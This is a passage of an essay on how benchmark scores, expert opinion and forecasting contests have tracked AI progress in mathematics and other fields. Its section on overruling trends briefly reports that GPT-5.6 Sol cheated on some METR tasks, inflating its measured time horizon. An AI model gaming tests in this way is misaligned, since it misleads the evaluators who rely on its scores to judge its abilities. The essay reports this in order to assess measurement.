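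A test's label can also misdescribe what it measures. Scores on one widely used test of social bias correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. In a typical question, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The passage doesn't contain the answer, so a model that answers "John" may be prejudiced or may have reasoned badly.

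Problems with benchmarks are common. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 specialists reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Only about half gave any justification for treating the test as a valid measure of the intended skill. The review stops in 2024 and leaves out tests that companies published elsewhere, so current practice may be better or worse.

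Leaked questions are the best-known defect of benchmarks. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has been public for years, and models did significantly worse when researchers gave them new questions of the same kind. Bean and colleagues warn that leaks are likely even when developers act in good faith. Even without a leak, training can drift towards a popular test because researchers keep the methods that raise scores on it. Burnham calls it "benchmaxxing" when developers put high scores ahead of the abilities the scores should reflect. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review for the European Commission's research centre that lists gaming among nine systemic problems with AI benchmarks.

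Even an expensive test can contain many faulty questions. The June 2026 revision of FrontierMath dealt with errors in 42% of its problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

Test tasks are also tidier than real work. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, supplies the documents a model needs and usually asks for a single document back. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the engineer Tom Adamczewski said that in 2020 he would have expected a model that scored 50% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, to affect the economy far more than such models did. Burnham replied that people had expected too much of the test. Models that did well on GPQA could answer self-contained science questions, but nobody had shown that this was most of a scientist's job.

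Of these defects, leaks and tidy tasks make a model look more capable than it is, which leads people to conclude too early that it has reached research-level skill. Errors in an answer key usually make it look less capable, because the program marks correct answers as wrong. Someone who corrects only for inflated scores may therefore reach that conclusion too late.

### When an expert should overrule the trend

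Meehl's example of the man with a broken leg shows when a person should overrule a formula. The formula uses the past habits of people without broken legs to predict whether he will go to the movies. Anyone can confirm that his leg is broken, which makes it almost certain that he won't go.

Knowing that a test is defective can be equally decisive. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks, and the highest estimate of its time horizon counted those runs as successes. Anyone who knew this had good reason to reject that estimate.

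Experts' doubts about what AI can do are seldom so conclusive. In January 2026 Litt said that models could not do any task that takes a person six months, and that they could not get to know a new mathematical object as people do unless a company trained a new model. He used the models constantly, and both observations were specific. He also put the chance of anyone proving the Riemann hypothesis within ten years at about 15%, and predicted that AI would not solve any of the Millennium Prize Problems on its own in that time. These are seven famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, each with a $1 million prize. A proof of the hypothesis made with AI came ten months later.

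Dan Romik, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, made a similar forecast in the commentary on Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. He wrote it for the full launch of Epoch AI's benchmark of unsolved problems in July 2026, six months after a pilot version. Romik expected at least one dramatic AI result within a year. But he thought that, over at least that period, AI's breakthrough proofs would be fairly short and would mostly produce counterexamples or rare objects. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about fluid flow. Mathematicians had also made crucial contributions to the solution. It was a counterexample, as Romik's forecast suggested, but it was 166 pages long.

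Litt and Romik described real limits of the models they knew. Those limits were good reasons to doubt that the same models would soon produce a major proof, but much weaker reasons to doubt that later models would, just as a broken leg keeps a man from the cinema tonight but not next year. An expert's objection deserves more weight in a forecast if the expert explains why the obstacle will last, for example because it depends on an experiment that nobody can speed up. The record of clinicians is another reason for caution about expert objections. Clinicians were free to act on any exception they noticed, yet they clearly beat the formulas in at most 16% of Grove's studies.

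### Grading finished work

Some people distrust both scores and impressions. They accept only finished work that experts have graded, ideally without knowing who or what produced it.

Experts' impressions can be wrong even about their own work. Litt suspects that many mathematicians misreport how much AI helps them, because a new tool is fun to use and few people run a rigorous test. When pressed for a number, Adamczewski guessed that AI had doubled his speed at building benchmarks, but he noted that people are bad at estimating this.

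The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad provided a better model. Google submitted its AI system's solutions anonymously, and the official judges marked them the same way as the students'. Two judges mark each script using a detailed scheme, which they extend when a solution uses an unexpected argument. Judges who do not know that a solution came from a machine cannot mark it more leniently or more strictly for that reason.

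In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Burnham suggests evaluating AI with other established ways of judging people's work. AI systems could submit papers to conferences, articles to law reviews or stories to writing contests. Whether AI makes people more capable is a separate question, which could be tested with an uplift trial in which the graders do not know who had access to AI. These methods all need a lot of skilled labour, and mathematics already has more papers than its referees can check carefully.

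### Unsolved problems as a test

FrontierMath: Open Problems, which Epoch AI first released as a pilot in January 2026, applies this approach to mathematics while keeping some of the convenience of a benchmark. Its problems have no known solutions, so no answer can leak.

The first version had 14 problems, which mathematicians proposed from their own research. The contributors estimated how many people had seriously tried each one, from 2–4 to 50–100. They also guessed how long the best-suited mathematician would need for an even chance of solving it, from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. Many of them warned Epoch AI that these times might be no better than noise.

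A program can check a solution that nobody has yet found if the problem asks for something concrete. One problem asked for a polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form the Mathieu group M23. A program can check a proposed polynomial quickly, but no known technique could find one that works. Other problems ask for a method that works for every whole number, and the program tests the method on numbers that are too large for a brute-force search and have no known answer.

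Mathematicians also judge the importance of each problem before anyone solves it. Epoch AI now uses four levels:

- moderately interesting: at least ten years old, with at least two teams having worked on it
- solid result: the kind of work that a strong researcher would be happy to produce routinely
- major advance: a result that people across a broad area, such as number theory, would notice
- breakthrough: a candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics

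Epoch AI also listed in advance the reasons it might discount a success. A person might have supplied the main idea, or an overlooked paper might already have contained most of the solution. A company might have used enormous computing power in place of insight, or the checking program might have accepted something weaker than the mathematician intended.

When the pilot came out, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could solve easier versions of the problems but made little progress on the problems themselves. Sometimes they recognised a problem as unsolved and gave up. Within about six months, an AI system had solved one of the problems, a conjecture about hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points) from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Brian planned to publish the result, which fits his earlier view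 that a solution would suit a specialist journal.

In August, mathematicians working with AI solved the M23 problem, which contributors had rated a major advance. Deciding who deserved the credit was harder than checking the polynomial. One of the mathematicians said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI contributions. Epoch AI first recorded the problem as solved by humans. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for cases where AI was instrumental but did not work alone, and applied it to several problems.

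Requiring a checkable answer also excludes much of mathematics. Romik pointed out that the benchmark could accept a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis but not a proof. It therefore could not have included the proof made with AI in November 2026.

A second benchmark requires models to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős, chosen by the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who considered them important and difficult. Five models each had one attempt at every problem, with a $300 budget per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and the others solved none. In the same month, the best score on the original FrontierMath, whose answers are known, was 94%. The kind of missing knowledge Litt describes could explain part of that gap, but the Erdős problems are also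 much harder, and writing a proof in Lean can be a large project in itself.

The Erdős results also show the failed attempts that announcements of successes leave out. In further attempts with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra brought its total to five solved problems. Each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Epoch AI describes its other benchmark of unsolved problems as a "denominator" for AI's achievements, because it shows how many comparable problems AI has failed to solve.

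### Evidence that arrives with the skill

The main objection to waiting for finished work is that it gives no advance warning. By the time experts have approved a proof, the model that produced it already exists. A full assessment can take much longer, because, as Bloom notes, the importance of a solution may not be clear for years or decades. The objection is stronger for dangerous skills, since the first conclusive evidence that AI can help make a biological weapon could be a finished weapon.

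The usual answer is that AI rarely acquires a skill all at once. An AI system solved a moderately interesting problem before AI helped to solve a major one, so success at the lower levels of a graded list can give some warning of success at the higher ones. A success rate of 3% can likewise be an early sign that such results will become routine. But both solutions on Epoch AI's list came within seven months of the pilot, which leaves little time to prepare.

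Developers have a model before the public does, so they can also gain some time by having experts grade its work before release. The company can then still add safeguards against misuse by outsiders. But grading before release doesn't address the risks of internal use, which begin as soon as the model works.

### Why expert opinion can lag

Experts can judge a finished proof well and still hold an outdated opinion of AI in general. The simplest cause is that they formed their opinion using an older model. A mathematician who tried the models of January 2026 on Epoch AI's unsolved problems would have seen little promise, and that opinion would have been wrong by the summer. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging the use of AI rose from 4% in April to 25% in August. Some authors may just have become more open about using it. But if the figures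 reflect real use, a survey in April would mostly have reached people who had not yet used AI for a paper.

Litt's case shows that regular use is not a complete remedy. When he thought about an open problem, he would first ask the models for ideas, and in January he found their ideas "almost always nonsense". He based his opinion of those models on plenty of experience, but he still expected too little of their successors.

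Experts may also discount real progress because they have seen so much exaggeration. Mathematicians had good reason to be wary after the spate of false Hodge papers, and Litt thought some AI companies were mainly doing public relations. Experts can also discount a forecast because of the reputation of the people making it. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, agrees that warnings about AI sounded like an apocalyptic religion and that the prominent forecaster Eliezer Yudkowsky came across as a prophet. Aaronson (2026) nevertheless concludes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that he was wrong about the importance of AI and Yudkowsky was right.

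There is less evidence that professional interests distort experts' judgment. Experts do have a lot at stake. Aaronson no longer expects anyone to need him to prove a theorem, and Litt wonders whether society will keep paying mathematicians if the public believes AI is better. But Litt says he would be fairly happy in a world where mathematicians ran seminars on AI's latest proofs, because he wants to understand the subject, which a machine cannot do for him. Experts who work for AI companies have the opposite interest, so a motive alone does not show whether an expert overrates or underrates AI.

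People may also raise the standard each time AI meets it. Aaronson calls this a "shell game". Twenty years ago, he writes, even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic would be when AI solved a Millennium problem. When it happened, people said that they had never doubted it and named something else that AI could not yet do. Litt has seen a milder version among mathematicians who say that a problem must have been easy if AI solved it, and that nobody needs to change their mind.

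They can reasonably reply that the difficulty of a problem is sometimes clear only after someone solves it. Litt and a colleague, Aaron Landesman, solved a 40-year-old problem but did not publish the result in the field's top journal, because the solution was less interesting than they had hoped. Litt suggests treating AI the same way, by asking whether its proof would be exciting if a person had written it.

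Rating problems in advance makes it harder to change the standard later, but does not prevent it. In July Epoch AI removed the hypergraph problem, the first on its list that AI had solved, because in hindsight it was not notable enough. Epoch AI made this decision after seeing the solution, though it may well have been fair, since under the new definition a problem from 2019 was too recent to count as even moderately interesting.

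## How well people have forecast test results

If benchmark scores are predictable, forecasters should be able to predict them a year or two ahead, and AI experts should do so more accurately than generalists. Since 2016, researchers have collected such forecasts from AI scientists, superforecasters and the public, and many of the outcomes are now known. Most groups expected slower progress than occurred. AI experts were usually more accurate than generalists, but nobody has shown that either group forecasts more accurately than a simple extrapolation of the trend.

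The experts in these studies mostly work on AI or on its economics and policy. Few are mathematicians forecasting a mathematics test, so the record is better evidence of how well experts on AI forecast results than of how well experts in the tested skill do.

### Researchers and prize contests, 2016 to 2022

In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when 32 tasks would become feasible, from folding laundry to writing good Python code. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports 352 respondents, though as few as 24 answered on some tasks. Respondents gave the years by which they thought each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible.

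Levermore (2023) checked the forecasts after about six years. The researchers had expected roughly nine of the tasks to be feasible by then, and Levermore judged that ten were. Their Brier score was 0.21, slightly better than always answering 50%. Levermore had first calculated 0.19 but changed the verdict on two tasks after readers objected.

Much of that score comes from getting the overall pace right. Someone who gave every task the same 28% chance, which also implies nine successes, would have scored 0.22. The researchers probably knew more than this comparison suggests, because Levermore's method rounded most of their probabilities down to 10%, 50% or 90%. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, so the researchers seem to have had some idea of which tasks would come first. Their forecasts were too late for Python, which they gave even odds within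 ten years, and too early for the video game Angry Birds, which they gave even odds within four.

Survey forecasts also depend partly on how the question is worded. Researchers asked when AI would have an even chance of producing a top-forty song gave a median answer of ten years. Others, asked how likely AI was to do so within ten years, gave a median of 27.5%.

The researchers' forecasts were less accurate when AI Impacts repeated the survey in mid-2022. They predicted that some tasks, such as writing a high-school history essay, were years away, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do them within months.

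The forecasting website Metaculus ran a prize tournament on AI progress, with questions that closed between six months and more than six years before their outcomes. For Open Philanthropy (2023), the grant-maker that commissioned the tournament, Javier Prieto scored the forecasts on the 69 questions that had clear outcomes by June 2023. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers, so the forecasts as a whole were not biased in either direction. About 70% of the forecasts beat a guess that spread probability evenly over the possible range, but the tournament's forecasts were still worse than the site's usual forecasts of quantities.

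In August 2021, the research group of University of California, Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt opened a contest to forecast AI scores on four benchmarks. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 per question. On MATH, a set of school mathematics competition problems that the group had helped create, the best AI score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%.

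Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The other two fell inside, with progress a little faster than expected on recognising actions in video and a little slower on classifying images altered to fool the system. If the intervals were well judged and the questions independent, two or more misses out of four would happen only about 5% of the time, but the questions were not independent.

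Two circumstances partly excuse the forecasters. Hypermind's software limited how wide an interval they could give on some questions. The record MATH score came out on the day the question closed, and they would have looked much better if it had come out a day later. But Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, which faced no such limit. For 2026, Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3%, and models reached that score four years earlier.

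### The odds on Olympiad gold

In November 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed the chance that an AI system would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants answer six set problems for marks. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance at 8% after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. Yudkowsky, who had spent less time on the question, said at least 16%.

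OpenAI announced a gold-level result on the International Math Olympiad in July 2025. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reports that the model had the same time limits as the contestants and no access to tools or the internet. Google's system reached the same standard that month.

Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but both men thought the result unlikely. Christiano had proposed measuring the difference in *bits*, where a forecaster earns one bit for giving twice as much probability as the other to what happened. Yudkowsky therefore earned one bit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. One bet of this kind is weak evidence of whose view of AI is better in general.

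Christiano also said his forecast was shaky because there was almost no trend to extrapolate and he had never worked on theorem proving. A commenter who had served on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a harder contest, thought Christiano had misjudged the problems. The commenter argued that existing software could probably solve most Olympiad geometry, and that a machine might need only one or two more problems of moderate difficulty to win gold. The commenter was right that gold was closer than it looked, but OpenAI reached it with a general language model instead of a combination of specialised solvers.

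### Experts against superforecasters in 2022

The most direct comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The institute's chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, whose earlier research found that experts forecast no better than crude rules. Participants answered questions on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease, and tried to persuade one another.

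By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that experts answering in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

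On AI the two groups were less alike. They gave these probabilities to what actually happened:

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but still thought each one less likely than not. By Christiano's measure, the experts outscored the superforecasters by nearly two bits on the Olympiad alone. Anyone who expected language models to improve quickly would have done better on all four outcomes, so they are not separate tests of the two groups.

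Individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. This is weaker evidence for extrapolation than it seems, because many of the 38 questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Mechanical rules are hard to beat on such questions, though a no-change rule would have failed badly on MATH.

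### The AI Digest survey of 2025

Respondents to AI Digest's survey, many of them early in AI careers, expected fast progress. According to Epoch AI, half thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. Here are their median forecasts for the best scores at the end of 2025. The last column gives the error in logits, or log-odds.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Error in logits |
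|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.55 too high |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.03 too low |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.57 too low |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.03 too low |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the performance of the code supplied with each task and a score of 1 matches that of human experts, so the scores are not percentages.

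Measured in percentage points, only the Cybench forecast was far off. A few dozen respondents explained their answers, and two mistakes stand out. Some called the test hard without looking at how fast scores were rising. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores that made their models look dangerous.

In logits, the seven-point error on SWE-bench was about as large as the 13-point error on OSWorld, because the SWE-bench scores were closer to 100%. The forecast implied about twice as much progress on SWE-bench as occurred. Epoch AI later pooled every model it had run on SWE-bench and found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of them, so the median respondent had expected a single model to solve more problems than all of them combined.

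The FrontierMath forecasts are harder to judge because people may have had different scores in mind when they answered. OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24% around that time, and AI Digest updated the reference scores several weeks after the survey opened. A forecast of 40% would have been remarkable from someone who knew only of the 2%, but someone who knew of the 24% only had to expect moderate progress, which is what happened in 2025.

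Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher scores than the others, but were no more accurate. Similarly, in the Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to how much danger people expected by 2100. A good record of predicting next year's scores is therefore a poor reason to trust someone's long-run forecasts.

### The expert panel and its updates

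The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, for its regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that forecasts were similar across these professions. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress, and the public expected even less.

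For FrontierMath, the median expert predicted a best score of 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public predicted 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected 90% or more. The best score reached 94% in September 2026. Other models also scored highly. The Aggregate Digest (2026) listed GPT-5.4 Pro fourth on the revised test in June, with 82%.

Even the slower of the two straight lines drawn earlier through the FrontierMath scores, the one starting in December 2024, would have reached 75% in late 2027. That was a poor forecast, but about three years closer than the experts' median. The comparison slightly favours the line because it includes the score from the end of 2025, after the panel had answered.

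In the fourth wave of the survey, in November and December 2025, experts forecast AI scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median expert forecast of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

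That result is less precise than it sounds because, as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 15% to 58%. The leading models had each solved one problem before, and together they had solved three. The median forecast for 2026 was equivalent to about two of the 15 problems, fewer than existing models had already solved between them.

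In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon, this time the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The best value when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these medians:

| Group | Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Year in which it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
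| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The figure passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months left.

METR's two published growth rates show what these forecasts assumed. They describe the 50% horizon, so applying them here assumes that the 80% version grows equally fast. Starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April, with 255 days left in the year:

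- doubling every seven months: 1.5 × 2^(255/213) = 3.4 hours
- doubling every 129 days: 1.5 × 2^(255/129) = 5.9 hours

The median expert's answer matches the older, slower trend almost exactly. For the longer forecast, experts expected growth to slow well below that rate, which would take the horizon to 8 hours in September 2027. Superforecasters expected 8 hours two years sooner than experts, so the experts' advantage on AI in the 2022 tournament did not carry over to this question.

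People who work closely with the measurements can also be too cautious. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey and has since joined METR, made a forecast in mid-January of the 50% horizon for 2026. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by early March the forecast seemed clearly too low.

### Todd's comparison with company leaders

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI progress and sits on the panel, compared several groups in October. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) rates superforecasters and the public as the slowest, AI experts as somewhat better, and company leaders as slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that if a leader said something would happen in six months, the best assumption was six to eighteen months.

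The comparison covers benchmark scores, METR's time horizons, company revenue, the use of AI at work, and unsolved mathematics, where most forecasts predicted much slower progress than occurred. It spans about 18 months and leaves out the longer record, including the 2016 survey in which researchers got the pace of progress about right. Those 18 months also unusually favoured people who habitually predict fast progress.

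The leaders also had the advantage of choosing what to predict in public and often how vaguely, while panel members had to answer fixed questions with numbers, including on subjects they might have preferred to avoid. Counting a prediction as correct if it came true up to a year late is also generous. Todd's ranking is reasonable evidence that the leaders had a better general sense of the pace of progress than the panel, but it does not show that they could forecast a particular score.

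In August 2025, Todd forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most of the panel expected. The score passed 40% a year before that date. The outcomes of three of his five formal forecasts were inside his intervals, and the other two were much higher than he expected. He also expected an 80% time horizon of six hours by the end of 2026, close to what the faster trend implies.

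### What the better forecasts had in common

Short-range forecasts were not reliably more accurate than long-range ones. The MATH forecast was made about nine months ahead and missed by 38 points, while the FrontierMath forecast in the AI Digest survey was made a year ahead and was almost exact. Open Philanthropy also found no strong evidence that forecasts of about two years in the Metaculus tournament were less accurate than those of under one year. Accuracy may still fall over longer periods, especially if people assume, as the panel seems to have done, that progress will soon slow down.

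Forecasters did better when they had a trend and used it. The policy researcher Miles Brundage reviewed his own forecasts, which had a Brier score of 0.22, in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018). He found that they were most accurate on familiar subjects and where he could extrapolate numbers, and worse where he relied on a few optimistic experts or a vague sense that a field was "hot". Forecasters also did worse on Cybench because they ignored the trend.

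But people have to choose which trend to use. Todd says his forecasts were too low partly because he was unsure in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often assumed a pace halfway between the old one and the new one, which was reasonable given the evidence at the time, but the faster pace continued.

Todd's other mistake was to underrate small gains at the low end of the percentage scale. Using the logit corrects this. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025, though few of the later forecasts' target dates have passed.

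Logits would not have predicted the jump on MATH. The forecasters expected a rise of 0.67 logits and the actual rise was 2.61, nearly four times as much. What the scale could have improved is their interval. An uncertainty of two logits either way sounds modest beside that jump, and gives

- lower end: logit(0.127) − 2 = −3.93, or 2%
- upper end: logit(0.127) + 2 = 0.07, or 52%

The result of 50.3% falls just inside the range. A range that wide around 12.7% is hard to justify if you think in percentage points, but large early jumps had happened before. On LAMBADA, an older language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication. The only published MATH results in 2021 also came from models that answered without working through the problem in steps, so there was an obvious improvement left to try.

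### Where forecasters expected too much

Forecasters have overshot most clearly just after a sudden improvement. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* (2024) had an early median of 65.7% from 15 forecasters, with half of their probability between 52% and 78.5%. The estimate later fell to 42.4%, with 22 forecasters. The result was 40.7%, well below the early range. Some forecasters who overshot on SWE-bench argued that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve. This was correct in general, but the best model was already past the middle of the curve.

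*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI soon automates its own development, also predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's creators, estimated that measured progress that year had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026 they had raised the figure to about 75%. These estimates combine benchmarks with other measures. The 65% figure came from averaging categories of predictions, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75% from the start.

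Eli Lifland had also forecast MATH in 2021, and afterwards he thought the result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without Hypermind's limits. He had greatly underestimated the pace of progress in this case, despite overestimating it in another. A fixed correction would not have solved the problem for the researchers of 2016 either. When Levermore divided their predicted waiting times by 1.5, so that every task was expected sooner, their Brier score worsened from 0.21 to 0.29.

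## Mathematics: what scores and mathematicians said before the results of 2026

Missed forecasts of test scores would matter less if the scores themselves had given good warning of real achievements. Mathematics allows a check, because two very large achievements came in autumn 2026. On 6 October OpenAI published AI-written results on 372 open problems. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. Before these results, people could judge AI's progress by FrontierMath scores, the expectations of mathematicians and AI researchers, or the research problems AI systems had already solved.

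### What a FrontierMath score measured

Epoch AI divides FrontierMath into a base set, called Tiers 1–3, and Tier 4, a smaller set of exceptionally hard problems. It keeps all but twelve of the problems across both sets private. During a test, the model can reason and run Python code, using up to a million tokens (short pieces of text). It then submits a small program that returns its answer. Each correct answer earns one point, with no partial credit, and the model doesn't have to prove that the answer is right.

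The best score was under 2% at the launch, and Todd puts it at 94% in September 2026. That same month, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had set a record on the mathematics-only version of its capabilities index.

The test conditions behind these scores changed over time. In December 2024, o3 raised the best score to 24% in an evaluation that OpenAI ran itself. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, OpenAI may have used a stronger set-up, more computing power or a different selection of problems. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the token limit tenfold because more and more models were running out of tokens.

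OpenAI also paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems, which is a reason to be careful with its own scores. But this cannot explain the general rise. On the old version, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on the base set and 19% on Tier 4, and an Anthropic model had the best score in June 2026, 87%.

The errors that Epoch AI fixed on 12 June 2026 are a bigger problem for anyone who relied on the scores. It corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. In January it had already found that its grader was rejecting correct answers from five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 to one Tier 4 problem. That tier has only 48 private problems, so each is worth about two percentage points.

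The faults probably made the benchmark look harder than it was. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the models of the time could solve less than 70% of FrontierMath. Between them, they had solved 57%. If all 147 faulty problems had been impossible to get right, the highest possible score would have been 58%. Many of the faults were surely less serious than that, but some of the problems that models seemed unable to solve may have had wrong answers in the answer key.

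### What people expected

Terence Tao was more accurate in forecasting what AI could do with a mathematician than what it could do alone. In 2023 he predicted a trustworthy AI co-author by 2026, which was the best of the early forecasts. He assumed that the AI would work with a mathematician and a proof checker, much as Claude did with Alpöge. His 2024 remark about FrontierMath's harder problems, which was too cautious, concerned models working without a mathematician.

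AI researchers' forecasts were much further off. In December 2024, according to Todd, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences predicted when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054. They knew how the models worked, but few would have known much about the problems. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted such progress. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Todd's own estimate was a 7% chance by December 2027.

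Metaculus users rightly thought it unlikely that an AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem before July 2025. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by clearthis and Caracoa, 73 forecasters gave a median chance of 1%, and no AI solved one in that period. A longer-term Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), asked when an AI working alone would first solve one. In January 2025 the median answer was December 2033, with a 39% chance before 2030. By June 2026 the median had moved later, to December 2035, and the chance before 2030 had dropped to 26.5%.

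The forecast date moved two years further into the future while the best FrontierMath score rose from 24% to 87%. This is weak evidence because only 14 people had answered by the time of the first forecast and 17 by the second, and some had probably not looked at the question for months. The question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, which can add a year or more, but neither this requirement nor the limits of the sample explain why the date got later.

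A question from isinlor (2020) asked, with no deadline, whether the next solution to a Millennium Prize problem would come from AI. In November 2025, forecasters gave this a 38% chance. Many of them evidently thought that AI could solve one eventually, but that people would do so first.

### Litt's bet, from terms to concession

Daniel Litt's bet grew out of a thread he posted on 9 March 2025, mocking the idea that AI would be better than people at everything. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the creators of FrontierMath, expected faster progress than Litt did, and the two worked out terms in public. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that Besiroglu staked $250 and Litt $750. Besiroglu would win if, by 2030, AI models could produce number theory papers on their own that Litt judged as good as those published in 2025 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top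 journals.

The stakes are fairly weak evidence of what Besiroglu believed. The bet was worth taking if he had more than a 25% chance of winning, so he could have accepted it and still thought that Litt would probably win. Litt's position is clearer, because he had said that models would do high-quality research "probably in the next couple of decades". He also thought AI would quite likely be involved in such a paper by 2030, as long as people did part of the work.

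At the start of August 2026, Litt conceded the bet, less than eighteen months into its planned run of about five years. No AI paper had yet met the terms, so his concession was also a forecast, though one based on much better evidence. He said one of the developments that changed his mind was OpenAI's announcement on 1 August of new results on ten long-standing problems.

He gave two reasons for having been wrong. Models in early 2025 knew far more than any person but did not do good research, so he concluded that they lacked some important abilities. They acquired some of those abilities more easily than he expected, and their superhuman knowledge made up for the lack of others. He had also assumed that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any other. In August he thought this was plainly false, and that the models' best work covered "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians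 do.

Litt's first reason raises a serious problem for expert judgment in general. The models did lack skills a human researcher needs, as he said, but he mistakenly treated the human way of doing research as the only one. An expert who lists what a model cannot do usually bases the list on how people work.

### First Proof

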